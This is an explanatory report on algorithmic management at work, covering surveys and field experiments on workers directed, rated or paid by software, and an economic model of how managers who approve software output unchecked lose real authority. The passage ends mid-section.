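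In a Joint Research Centre study, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped workers by the combination of tools used to manage them. About 7 per cent have both physical tracking and automated direction, mostly in mining, transport and logistics, and they report more stress and less autonomy and flexibility. Another 9 per cent, most often in finance and insurance, have software that monitors their activity and evaluates their performance. The researchers found no significant disadvantage for this group.

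That looks like the opposite of Eurofound's result, because here workers under direction are worse off and those under monitoring and evaluation are not. The jobs probably explain much of the disagreement. Physical tracking is most common among people who drive for a living, work at night, work long days and earn little, and many of them would be tired and stressed even without the software. Sixty per cent of lorry drivers in the survey had a tracking system in the vehicle, compared with 8 per cent of workers overall.

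The same survey also measured workers' autonomy over the order, method and speed of their tasks, which is close to decision authority. Workers under more kinds of monitoring tended to have slightly less autonomy. The correlation was −0.07, which means that differences in monitoring account for about 0.5% of the variation in autonomy between workers (0.07² ≈ 0.005).

An average over every job in Europe can hide larger effects in particular workplaces. In a survey of Swedish warehouse workers published by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), the workers most exposed to algorithmic control felt the least autonomy. They also reported heavier workloads and less trust between themselves and their employer. This fits what Swedish pickers said about their headsets, but a worker who feels less autonomous usually can't tell whether a manager, a head office or a vendor now makes the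 decisions she used to make.

Freelancers who find work through online platforms report much more control by software than employees do. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 of them in 15 EU countries. Most do skilled work such as software development, teaching or translation, and the client may be in another country. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that 78 per cent had their time tracked, 67 per cent had their communications monitored, and 53 per cent worked under screen monitoring, which includes screenshots and logs of their keystrokes. The researchers then grouped the workers by how platforms combine such practices, with the shares given in Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*:

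| Type of control | Share of respondents | Choice of tasks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive control | 43% | Restricted | Intensive |
| Gamified assignment | 29% | Restricted | Moderate |
| Freelance surveillance | 14% | Mostly free | Intensive |
| Low control | 14% | Mostly free | Minimal |

"Gamified" means that the platform uses points and leaderboards, which can affect who gets the next job. In total, 72 per cent of respondents had limited say over which tasks they did (the sum of the first two rows). Software accounts for only part of that control, because Eurofound counts tasks assigned by the client as well as those assigned automatically.

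More than half of the software developers were under comprehensive control, and 10 per cent were under low control. Taylor's instruction cards suited work that managers could break into standard steps, and researchers have often assumed that algorithmic management suits the same kind of work. Eurofound suggests that platforms apply it to professional services by splitting them into smaller tasks that software can track.

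The researchers used a convenience sample, meaning whoever they could readily recruit, so the percentages can't be generalised to all platform workers. Platform work of every kind makes up only about 2 to 5 per cent of EU employment. Workers aged 50 to 65 reported less monitoring than younger ones, perhaps because an established reputation lets them choose platforms that interfere less.

### When ignoring the software needs a reason

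Interviews can reveal what a question about "automated decisions" misses. Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces and asked each to demonstrate the system they used. The workers needed different things from the software depending on whether it assisted them, made a decision they had to explain, or directed their work. Min Kyung Lee also led the 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers.

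The doctors' software flagged possible problems on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the doctors made the final decision. They wanted help checking its output. One radiologist, for example, wanted the system to warn him when poor image quality made it less reliable at finding a bleed. Experienced doctors preferred short signals, while trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from.

In the banks, software approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. The system approved one loan officer's customer and refused the customer's friend, who was in a very similar situation. The officer could only tell them he didn't know why. Other staff saw the system refuse customers without considering that medical bills or a natural disaster had caused their bankruptcy, and had little way to record the exception. They needed reasons they could give the customer and a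 way to correct the case.

The remaining five worked under systems that directed them, or whose recommendations their colleagues expected them to follow. The researchers distinguished these workers, who had to justify departing from the software, from a doctor who rejects a suggestion as a normal part of the job. A recruiting director said that once the AI has made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

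His system formally only recommends, but in practice it decides unless somebody is willing to argue with the team, which puts it a step higher on the scale of delegation. If the Eurobarometer had surveyed his firm, the firm could truthfully have answered that people make the decisions.

Directed workers also wanted to question patterns more than single instructions. A crew member at a restaurant chain wondered why the system kept putting the same colleague at the bar. He suspected the reason was the colleague's speed, but had no way to check. An explanation of one day's assignment would not have helped much, since any one day can look reasonable. The cause could be a recorded time or a penalty in the objective function, like the ones that decided who got the heavy job in the example of Ana, Ben and Cho.

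The same crew member missed talking to managers and other workers, which happened much less once the system gave the assignments. Eurofound, by contrast, found that employees whose tasks a program allocates were more likely to report greater interaction with colleagues. A survey of that size is much better evidence than five interviews of how common such an experience is, though the interviews describe it in more detail.

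Some of the differences in the 16 interviews may come from the workers' industries, as Lee, Lee and Mutlu acknowledge. Nearly all the assisted workers were doctors, and all those explaining automated decisions worked in finance. The researchers also did not interview the people who chose or configured the systems. In the bank, for example, software issued the refusal, but somebody may have set the lending rules and still be able to change them.

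### Ways round the software

Workers sometimes ignore systems they are required to follow. At the restaurant chain, someone came in to check whether the crew was following the software and nagged them when they weren't. The crew complied for a while, then went back to their own way of working. A supply chain analyst in the same study complained that people who ignore the system disrupt everyone else's work. Overrides like the crew's may never appear in the software's records, or may appear there only as poor performance.

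Platform workers have more elaborate methods, which researchers call "algoactivism". Haaga-Helia describes a study by Tuomi and colleagues of food couriers in Finland, who share ways of getting round the app's control even though they compete for orders. The platforms tell them little about how the algorithms work, so the couriers have to learn from one another.

These tricks may not last. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026) examines worker resistance through 37 interviews with managers of digital labour platforms. The platforms keep adapting to what workers do. Each change can leave less room for the next workaround, so workers may end up strengthening the systems they are trying to resist.

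This is some of the better evidence on who gains the authority that workers lose. If a platform's managers can notice and block a workaround, people at the company still control the software, and the couriers have lost authority to the company rather than to the algorithm. However, the managers were describing their own work and may have overstated their control.

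## What do experiments show about people who are directed by software?

Eurofound's survey linked scheduling software to job strain but could not show that the software caused it. Experiments suit that question better because researchers randomly assign people to work under software or a person, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Some experiments test whether people follow the software's instructions and whether they get more done. In others, software rates people's work or sets their pay, and researchers study their reactions. Workers often ignored instructions that made their jobs harder, but they objected less reliably when software paid them less.

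### Advice that makes more work

Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm*, tested an algorithm at a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week the algorithm chose which products every machine in an area should stock, then used that week's sales figures to choose again. It raised revenue in simulations but not in the field experiment, because on average the workers didn't follow it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2023).

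Although these workers had incentives to sell more, HKUST (2022) reported in an earlier summary that they gave the extra work as their main reason for not complying. If the algorithm's objective function counted only revenue, it gave no weight to the time a worker spends swapping one drink for another. It's hard to call the workers mistaken for counting that time, since the company pays for it too.

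Kawaguchi also fed the workers' own sales forecasts into the algorithm, which made them slightly more willing to follow its advice. The effect was larger for experienced workers and for those whom the company normally allowed to make more decisions. This second group was also less willing to follow the advice to begin with. People used to making decisions may therefore have resisted direction most but also responded most to having their views taken into account, although Kawaguchi did not randomly assign experience or discretion.

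Packers in Alibaba's warehouses, where software tells them which items to put in which box and in what order, departed from their instructions much less often. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that this slowed packing down. Sometimes packers had information that the algorithm lacked, and a better solution. At other times they couldn't carry out the instructions exactly, or didn't want to.

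The researchers then changed the algorithm to predict which packages a packer was likely to move to a larger box, and to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. Among the packages that the new version targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

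Overrides fell by about a fifth because the software's instructions had moved closer to what the packers were going to do anyway. A falling override rate can therefore mean that workers have more influence over the instructions, though someone who looked only at the logs might conclude that they had become more obedient.

Advice can also raise output substantially, at least when people are free to ignore it. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI assistance raised customer-support workers' productivity by 15 per cent on average, with larger gains for the less skilled. Ju and Aral's own experiment assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more ads per worker, with better text but worse images.

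In Ju and Aral's experiment, people directed the AI, and only they could submit an ad. They kept the final say but did less of the writing, making 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text than people in all-human teams.

### What the managers in Peru knew

A vending-machine worker can ignore advice they dislike, but *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested what happens when software takes the choice away from a manager. The researchers worked with OEFA, Peru's national agency for enforcing environmental law. Its legal analysts handle cases against firms, and a case expires if they take too long. Team leaders had always assigned the cases, which often left some analysts with far more work than others.

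In 2023 the agency built an algorithm, with help from an outside consultant, to assign the cases to analysts. The algorithm used each case's complexity, the deadlines, the expected number of days for each stage and each analyst's capacity. The agency generated many possible allocations and chose the one with the highest projected output.

In the experiment, the algorithm assigned cases to 56 analysts and managers assigned cases to another 39, with 1,405 cases in total. The algorithm first drew up lists for everyone. The agency then erased the lists for the 39 and asked managers to divide those same cases among them as they liked, so both groups worked on a similar mix.

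Analysts who got their lists from their managers finished 44.1 per cent of their cases by the end of the year, compared with 37.8 per cent for those who got them from the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the cases and the analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm's lists lowered the completion rate by 5 percentage points. A gap that large would appear by chance about seven times in a hundred if the algorithm made no difference, so the evidence is only suggestive. Fines and appeals did not differ clearly between the groups, so the managers' group probably did not finish more cases by doing sloppier work.

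The algorithm seems to have reduced completion because it spread complex cases more evenly between experienced and newer analysts. Under managers, a case on an experienced analyst's list was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one on a newer analyst's list. Under the algorithm, the difference was 3 points. The algorithm reduced completion by less than one point for simple cases and by an estimated nine to ten points for complex ones.

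Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that managers knew things about their staff that are hard to put in a database, such as who writes well and who copes under pressure. That may be true, but their best evidence concerns years of experience, which the agency had on file and the algorithm didn't use. The agency also ran the algorithm in June 2023, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so no method could have matched them to suitable cases. A better algorithm might have closed much of the gap with the managers. Testing whether managers have knowledge that software cannot get would require comparing them with an algorithm that uses everything in the personnel files.

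The managers may also have had an easier job than usual. They were responsible for fewer than half the analysts, so they had more time to think about each one.

The experiment also included a milder use of software, which gave randomly chosen cases suggested completion dates that analysts were free to ignore. Those cases were about 4 percentage points more likely to be finished on time. Almost all the benefit appeared among analysts whose managers had picked their cases, though the difference between these analysts and the others is too uncertain to rely on. Analysts may also have moved the dated cases ahead of undated ones on the same list.

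In the Peruvian case, the choice of who does what passed from team leaders to the officials and the consultant who set the algorithm's parameters, so it would be a stretch to describe this as people losing authority to a machine. The analysts received a spreadsheet in August whether team leaders or the algorithm assigned the work.

### The same list, from a person or a machine

An earlier warehouse experiment, reported in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022), was much more favorable to software. Pickers at an Alibaba warehouse walk the shelves with a list of about 20 items, and in 2019 they normally took each new printed list from a pile on a table. For 15 days, the researchers had some pickers scan a bar code to get a list from a machine, while others got theirs from a person. According to UCLA Anderson Review's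 *Startling Productivity Leap*, the 50 pickers were split evenly between the two groups, and all earned an hourly wage.

The person handing out lists was secretly following the same algorithm, according to the Olin Blog, from the business school at Washington University in St. Louis. So the groups got equally difficult work, and the only real difference was who seemed to be choosing it. Pickers who thought an algorithm was choosing worked 15.6 to 17.9 per cent faster. They also rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a very large difference for a survey answer. The biggest gains came from people who said they cared most about fairness. A second experiment with different workers gave similar results.

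Pickers may suspect a person of saving the easy lists for friends, and it is harder to suspect a bar-code scanner of that. But the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm was better than the old system, because neither group used the old system. Under it, workers took the next list from a pile, so nobody favoured anyone. The machine may have made people work faster, or the human distributor may have made the other half work more slowly.

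The two experiments also involve different kinds of work. Lists of 20 items are much more alike than legal cases, so little is lost when a machine assigns them without knowing the pickers, and a process that looks fair can bring some benefit. Ferreira and Cermeño León also looked for a fairness benefit in assigning legal cases, by checking whether the algorithm did better in teams with more uneven workloads, but found no sign of one.

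### Lower pay from an AI manager

In Bai and colleagues' experiment, pickers earned the same hourly wage whoever handed them the list. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues gave the manager control over pay. They recruited 382 players to work in a workplace they built inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools.

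In each of three rounds, workers had ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe. They could choose among several ways to make it. Beforehand, they rated themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced players. After each round, the manager rated them on the same scale, and this rating determined their pay for the round: nothing for a beginner, 20 cents for an intermediate player and 50 cents for an advanced one.

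The researchers assigned each worker at random to one of four managers:

- a human player who had been among the quickest to pass the training
- a human player who saw an AI's recommendation before giving a rating
- the AI behind those recommendations, which rated workers by how fast they moved through the steps towards a pickaxe, using rules that people had defined
- another AI, which had learned from the ratings that online workers gave to videos of people playing

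| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Video-trained AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers' ratings of themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | (28 cents) |

The figure in brackets is what managers would have paid if they had accepted the workers' self-assessments. Human managers paid slightly more than that. The rule-based AI paid almost 40 per cent less than the human managers, and the video-trained AI paid about 60 per cent less.

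The rule-based AI gave half as many "beginner" ratings as the human managers, so fewer people earned nothing from a round. But it rated nearly everyone "intermediate", which paid little. If an intermediate rating had paid 30 cents, the same ratings would have produced average pay of about 33 cents under the human managers and 27 cents under the rule-based AI, a cut of 17 per cent. The size of the pay cut therefore depended heavily on the pay scale, which the researchers had chosen.

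After each rating, workers said how fair it was. Under human managers, workers felt much more fairly treated when the rating matched or exceeded their own than when it fell short. Under the rule-based AI, these differences were less than half as large. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low mark from a person as a sign of disrespect, but see less intention behind one from a program. When a human gave the ratings with the AI's advice, workers again reacted to being marked down.

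The researchers measured motivation by asking workers about enjoyment, effort, pressure and freedom of choice. People who felt fairly treated in one round tended to be more motivated in the next. Motivation fell under the video-trained AI, which workers also rated as less fair. The researchers found no clear fall in motivation or fairness ratings under the rule-based AI, and they conclude that an AI can cut wages without damaging morale.

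That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Motivation fell by an estimated 0.07 on the researchers' scale under the rule-based AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05. The fall under the video-trained AI was 0.14, which is inside that interval. So the rule-based AI may have done no harm to motivation, or as much harm as the video-trained AI. There is stronger evidence that workers reacted less to a low rating from the rule-based AI.

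The stakes were also small. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, regardless of ratings. Over three rounds, a typical worker earned a total of about $8.67 under a human and $8.34 under the rule-based AI, so a 40 per cent cut in the bonus reduced total earnings by about 4 per cent. Many people would accept losing 33 cents, but a courier would probably not accept losing 40 per cent of a week's income.

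Other limits make it harder to apply the result to ordinary jobs. Seventy per cent of the workers were men, their average age was 26, and the job lasted about 40 minutes. Workers couldn't talk to their managers or to one another. The video-trained AI was both stingier and built differently, so it is unclear which difference turned workers against it.

It is also unclear whether the AI ratings were wrong. Lower ratings might be more accurate, because human managers tend to be lenient when pay depends on their ratings. IZA, a research network in labour economics, describes an experiment in which a language model and human raters received the same performance information. The model was considerably more accurate and showed none of the humans' leniency. Unlike the humans, it also gave the same ratings whether or not they affected the worker's bonus.

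If managers are commonly lenient, part of what workers earn comes from that leniency, even though no contract mentions it. An employer who replaces these managers with an accurate AI cuts pay without announcing it. That doesn't excuse the Minecraft managers, because an AI that gives 88 per cent of people the same rating isn't making fine distinctions, and nobody had an agreed measure of how good the workers really were.

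### Who wants to be marked by an AI?

Software did well at giving feedback, a gentler test than pay, until people knew where the feedback came from. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a large financial services company gave 265 employees feedback on their work from either an AI or human managers. The company separately randomised whether it told employees the feedback came from an AI or a manager, so some in each group were wrong about the source.

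Employees whose feedback came from the AI performed 12.9 per cent better than those whose feedback came from a manager. The AI found more mistakes and gave more suggestions for correcting each one. Employees who believed their feedback came from an AI, whether or not it did, performed 5.4 per cent worse. They trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them. Employees who had been at the company longer were less affected.

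If the two effects multiply, a company that disclosed the AI would still gain about 7 per cent by using it (1.129 × 0.946 = 1.068), while one that hid it would gain 12.9 per cent. Firms therefore have a reason not to disclose the AI, even where its feedback is good and staff might accept it in time. Tong and colleagues recommend explaining the AI's purpose and scope to staff, and perhaps using it only with experienced employees at first.

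People can also dislike an AI evaluator before it has evaluated anything. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They told some volunteers that a group of people would rate the messages, and others that an AI algorithm would. Some could also earn up to a dollar for a good rating, plus ten dollars if their message was among the best 20. The researchers timed how long all the volunteers spent writing, without telling them.

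The volunteers wrote for about five minutes on average. Those who cared less about food shortages wrote for 36 to 40 seconds less, or 12 to 14 per cent, when they expected an AI to rate them. Performance pay did not make up for this. Volunteers who cared more about the cause wrote for about as long whether or not they expected an AI to rate them, so the overall effect was smaller and less certain.

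The main complaint was that an AI couldn't tell a good message from a bad one. Volunteers also thought it less fair and less transparent, but doubts about its competence explained more of the lost effort, though still only about a quarter of it. Abel and colleagues told one group, truthfully, that the AI would look for sympathy, emotional impact and relatability. These volunteers believed this and expected emotional language to score well, but they didn't try any harder.

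A week later the researchers told people how their messages had been rated and asked them to write a campaign slogan, this time without offering anyone money. Among people who had never had performance pay, those with a poor rating from an AI spent about 20 per cent less time on the slogan than those with a poor rating from humans. Good ratings made everyone think better of the process, but people rated well by an AI still trusted the process less than those rated well by humans.

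*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that people produced more when they knew an AI would judge their work, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models. A manager who measured only quantity would probably have considered the AI evaluator a success.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments that varied who people thought was in charge have produced nearly every possible answer:

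| Experiment | Workers | What some of them believed | Effect of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Warehouse pickers | An algorithm chose their lists | 16 to 18 per cent faster |
| Tong and colleagues | Staff at a financial company | An AI wrote their feedback | 5.4 per cent worse performance |
| Abel and colleagues | Volunteers writing messages | An AI would rate their writing | 12 to 14 per cent less time among the less committed |
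| Almog and colleagues | People doing an online task | An AI would judge their work | More output, of lower quality |

Much of the disagreement makes sense given what the software replaced. A person who hands out warehouse lists contributes little except the possibility of favouritism, so workers lose nothing they value when a machine does it. Someone who writes an appeal for a food bank wants a reader who can be moved by it. Employees in finance want feedback they can learn from, and may see an AI coach as a step towards losing their jobs. On this view, how people feel about software as a boss depends on what it can do and what the human did before.

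Whether people react to an actual AI or to the idea of one also matters. Many earlier studies asked participants to imagine an AI manager or only pretended to have one, and Dong and colleagues argue that the idea can be more off-putting than the experience. In Abel and colleagues' main task, the researchers measured volunteers' effort before anyone had seen a rating, so the whole effect came from what people expected. The AI that rated them was GPT-4, which is far behind current models, but the volunteers didn't know that. A better model would not have changed the result unless people already expected better of AI.

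Longer exposure to software management could change the results in either direction. The gains in the warehouse lasted beyond the first day, which makes novelty a less likely explanation, but the experiment ended after 15 days. In Peru, the gap between the algorithm and the managers widened over several months as unfinished cases piled up. Participants in the Minecraft experiment worked for 40 minutes, which was too short for them to build up a grievance or to get so used to an AI manager that a human one would seem odd.

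The most important difference between these experiments and ordinary jobs is probably the freedom to leave. An online volunteer loses nothing by writing for 40 seconds less. A packer or courier who does less may lose pay or the job, and so may put up with treatment that a volunteer wouldn't, or resist in ways that the software doesn't record. A packer's continued compliance may therefore be poor evidence of what the packer thinks of the instructions.

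### Can workers' objections keep managers in check?

When a human manager underpays workers or assigns work unfairly, they complain, slow down or quit, and the manager may hesitate to do it again. These reactions also restrain the employer, who would usually like to spend less on wages. If people object less when software makes the same decision, the employer has more room to cut pay or raise targets. Dong and colleagues call this "silent exploitation".

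Workers' anger was never a very accurate check on managers, however. Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 people into teams of three to find the robber in a cartoon. Each team had a human or AI manager, who was supposed to award an extra £0.50 to the best player. The choice was random, but the winners still rated their manager more trustworthy, competent and fair than the losers did, whether they thought it was a person or an AI.

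Losing players also judged managers with a female identity especially harshly, and female AI managers most harshly of all. A company that relied on complaints to find unfair decisions would have investigated some of these lotteries and not others, depending on the manager's name and picture.

So people may protest at a fair draw they lost and accept a poor rating they had reason to question. Abel and colleagues' volunteers didn't protest but wrote for less time, which an employer could easily attribute to laziness. An objection can correct something only if it reaches somebody who can tell what went wrong and has the power to change it.

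University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a case study, rather than an experiment, that Jason Thatcher and colleagues published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. The study goes back to 2010, when Wikipedia was deciding whether to let a program called ClueBot remove vandalism automatically. ClueBot caught about 70 per cent of the edits that people had identified as vandalism. It could also overrule an honest editor, but editors had people they could go to.

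The researchers reviewed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders. Editors couldn't change the bot themselves, but they could take their objections to a committee that decided what it was allowed to do. The committee went back to the developers, who refined the rules, limited the bot's authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Over time, the bot's error rate fell.

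The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the objections caused the improvement. Developers might have fixed many of the errors anyway. Unlike most warehouse pickers, Wikipedia's editors are also unpaid, used to arguing in public, and able to leave without losing any income. The Minecraft workers, by contrast, had no committee and no way of talking to one another, so a player under the rule-based AI could not find out that players under human managers were earning 11 cents more a round.

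## Can authority pass to software while a manager still signs off?

A worker who objects to a rota usually takes it to a manager, who can fix it only if she can tell what is wrong with it. Finding out takes time, so if the software's rotas are usually good, she may do best to approve most of them unread. She then keeps the formal authority over the rota but loses much of the real authority. An economic model shows when this is worthwhile for her, and experiments with managers and recruiters have tested parts of the model.

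### How much checking is worth the trouble?

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss and a subordinate, such as a chief executive and a division manager. Suppose instead that the boss runs a shop, the subordinate is scheduling software, and the decision is next week's rota. Many rotas are possible. They look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one would be a disaster. The outcome depends on three numbers:

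- E is the probability that the manager studies the options well enough to find the best one. She chooses E, and a higher E costs her more time.
- e is the probability that the software finds the rota that scores best on its own objective function.
- a is the probability that the software's choice is also the best one for the manager. In this simple version, any other choice is worth nothing to her.

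If the manager has found the best rota, she uses it, whatever the software recommends. If she hasn't but the software recommends one, she approves it, because picking a different rota at random could be much worse. If neither has found a rota, she changes nothing.

Let the best rota be worth 1 to her, and let checking cost E²/2, so that each extra bit of checking costs more than the last. Her expected payoff is

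E + (1 − E)ae − E²/2

Checking slightly more gains her 1 − ae, the gap between the best rota and what she can expect from the software. It costs her E. She does best where the two are equal:

E = 1 − ae

The software's real authority is the probability that its choice takes effect unchecked, which is (1 − E)e.

Now suppose that a is 0.8 and the vendor improves the software, so that e rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

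| What happens | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The manager finds the best rota herself | 60% | 24% |
| She approves the software's choice unchecked, and it is the best | 16% | 58% |
| She approves the software's choice unchecked, and it isn't the best | 4% | 14% |
| Neither finds a rota | 20% | 4% |

Her checking falls from 0.60 to 0.24, and the software's real authority rises from 0.20 to 0.72, although her job description is the same and she can still overrule any rota.

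Her payoff also rises, from 0.58 to 0.79, because she spends less time checking and ends up with the best rota more often. If she had kept checking as much as before, it would have risen only to 0.72. Approving rotas unread is therefore not necessarily lazy, even though the share of bad rotas that she approves more than triples.

The software's log would give a misleading picture of this change. The manager overrules a recommendation only when she has checked it and disagrees, so she overrules a share E(1 − a) of them. That share falls from 12 to about 5 per cent, although the software still recommends the wrong rota one time in five. Overrides in the shop fall because the manager checks less often, whereas those at Alibaba's warehouses fell because the software had adapted to the packers.

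### Trusting the software too much

This example assumes that the manager knows how well the software serves her. Suppose instead that she believes a is 0.8 when it is 0.4, perhaps because the objective function leaves out how many of her staff quit over their shifts. She still checks 24 per cent of the time, and her payoff is 0.50. If she had known the true figure, she would have checked 62 per cent of the time and had a payoff of 0.57.

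A payoff of 0.50 is also what she would get with no software at all, by checking everything herself. Writing â for the value she believes in, her payoff is

½ + (âe)² × (a/â − ½)

Better software therefore helps her only if the true value of a is more than half of what she believes. At exactly half, as here, the vendor's improvements don't change her payoff. Below half, she would do better without the software, and each increase in e makes her worse off. If a were really 0.2, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95 would cut her payoff from 0.46 to 0.36, because she would check less and approve more rotas that don't suit her.

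Managers can easily overestimate a system that is very good at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) links this unevenness to a gap between the reliability measured by a benchmark and the reliability a user gets in practice. The gap is wider for more uneven systems. A manager who approves most rotas without reading them also has few chances to find out that she was wrong.

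The same work describes a conflict of interest that can arise even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose handing a task to AI unchecked costs the firm £50 in expected errors but saves the worker effort he would pay £80 to avoid. He hands it over, and the firm bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also treats workers as rational, and finds that tiny differences in how well they can verify the AI's output may lead to sharply different behaviour. One supervisor could therefore read every rota while another with nearly the same skills reads almost none.

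The shop manager may face the same conflict. The hours she saves count in her payoff, but her employer may care only about the rota. The probability of ending up with the best one is

1 − ae + (ae)²

which is 100 per cent with no software, when she checks everything. It falls to 76 per cent when e is 0.5 and recovers only to 82 per cent when e is 0.95. Whether the employer gains depends on what she does with the time.

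### What changes when the subordinate is software

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate chooses how hard to look for good options, and he stops trying if his boss keeps overruling him. She therefore gains something by leaving him alone. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best by giving a boss slightly more subordinates than she can supervise efficiently, because her subordinates then believe she will be too busy to interfere.

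Scheduling software doesn't look harder for a good rota when its manager is busy, so overload keeps its drawback but loses its benefit. Suppose the shop manager has to approve the output of five such systems, and the burden of checking depends on how much she checks in total. At the higher level of e, she then checks each one about 5 per cent of the time, a fifth as often as she would check a single system. Each system's real authority rises from 0.72 to 0.90, even though the software hasn't changed.

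In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) raised the same possibility for machines: real authority moves to the machine if human judgement gets worse as people oversee more situations. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls it a crucial open question how many AI agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors.

Deadlines have a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who loses money by waiting makes only a cursory check, or none if she trusts the subordinate enough. A store manager has days to look at a rota, but a dispatcher at a ride-hailing company could not read a batch of matches that the software replaces every few seconds. The dispatcher could only step in after the matches had gone ahead. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The boss reverses a decision only when the mistake costs more than the reversal,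 so small mistakes stand, however many there are.

Software also breaks the model's assumption that a subordinate who has learned nothing will admit it. In the model, he does so because a random choice could hurt him too, so an uninformed boss can safely follow any recommendation she gets. A scheduler will usually produce a rota even if the sales forecast behind it is worthless, and a language model can write a confident plan for a shop it knows little about. Unless the developers have built in a reliable warning, the manager can't tell a recommendation based on good information from one that isn't.

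The subordinate's motives matter as well. A human subordinate may recommend a project because it means less work for him or helps his career. Scheduling software has no such motives, so when its choices don't suit the manager, the cause is its weights, its data or its training. A figure of 0.72 for the software's real authority therefore measures how much authority the manager has lost, but not who gained it. If a regional director chose the penalties and studies the results every month, much of that authority belongs to the director. It has passed to the software in a stronger sense only if the director and the vendor don't check the results either.

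### Why an owner might leave decisions to people

A hotel supervisor might spend ten minutes every morning finding out which housekeepers are unwell. If the software sends out the same room list regardless of what she learns, she has little reason to ask. The hotel then loses information it may have no other way to get.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an owner who can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the owner wants, but the person has a reason to study the options only if they might get to decide. An owner who needs that effort is more likely to leave the decision with the person, even if the AI would often choose better. The owner may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or adopt one that may be biased.

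In the rota example, too, a firm that cares only about getting the best rota could have reason to pay for worse software, odd as that seems. It gets the best rota 84 per cent of the time when e is 0.25, but only 76 per cent of the time when e is 0.5. The manager checks less when the software is better, and the improvement in the software doesn't make up for the lost checking. The firm would have to raise e to about 0.95 to recover most of the loss.

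Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, reach a related result for teams whose members can see how hard their colleagues are working. A firm may do best to leave some of its AI capacity unused. In their model, the firm replaces workers at the start and end of a workflow but keeps the one in the middle, because information about effort passes through that worker.

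Each of these results gives an employer a selfish reason to keep people in charge of some decisions. That reason lasts only as long as those people have, or can get, information that the software can't get. Once the software can identify who is unwell from a message or a sensor, the owner no longer needs ten minutes of the supervisor's time.

Evidence on these choices is scarce. Of the 120 papers on human-centred workplaces that Espinal Maya reviewed, only 14 deal directly with who gets decision authority.

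### The same errors under another name

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's output even when they have good evidence against it. A low rate of checking doesn't prove this bias, because the shop manager who checks 24 per cent of the time is making a sensible choice. Researchers can test for the bias by keeping the quality of the work fixed and changing something that shouldn't matter.

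In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) changed the description of who had done the work to examine what happens when companies give an AI agent a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Their example is a finance agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to approve, reject or hold each one. A human manager must sign off before any money leaves the company, but how much protection this gives depends on what the manager reads.

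The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23 per cent said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, the researchers invited them to an experiment and analysed the results of 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Those in human resources got job descriptions, and those in finance got budgets.

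The researchers randomly told managers that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or from a human employee called Alex. They measured error detection with the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

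Across all the managers, the label did not significantly affect error detection, requests for further review or managers' view of their own responsibility. The differences were much larger among managers whose companies already had AI agents on a chart. The right-hand column of the table shows the average for the AI tool plus the estimated effect of the label.

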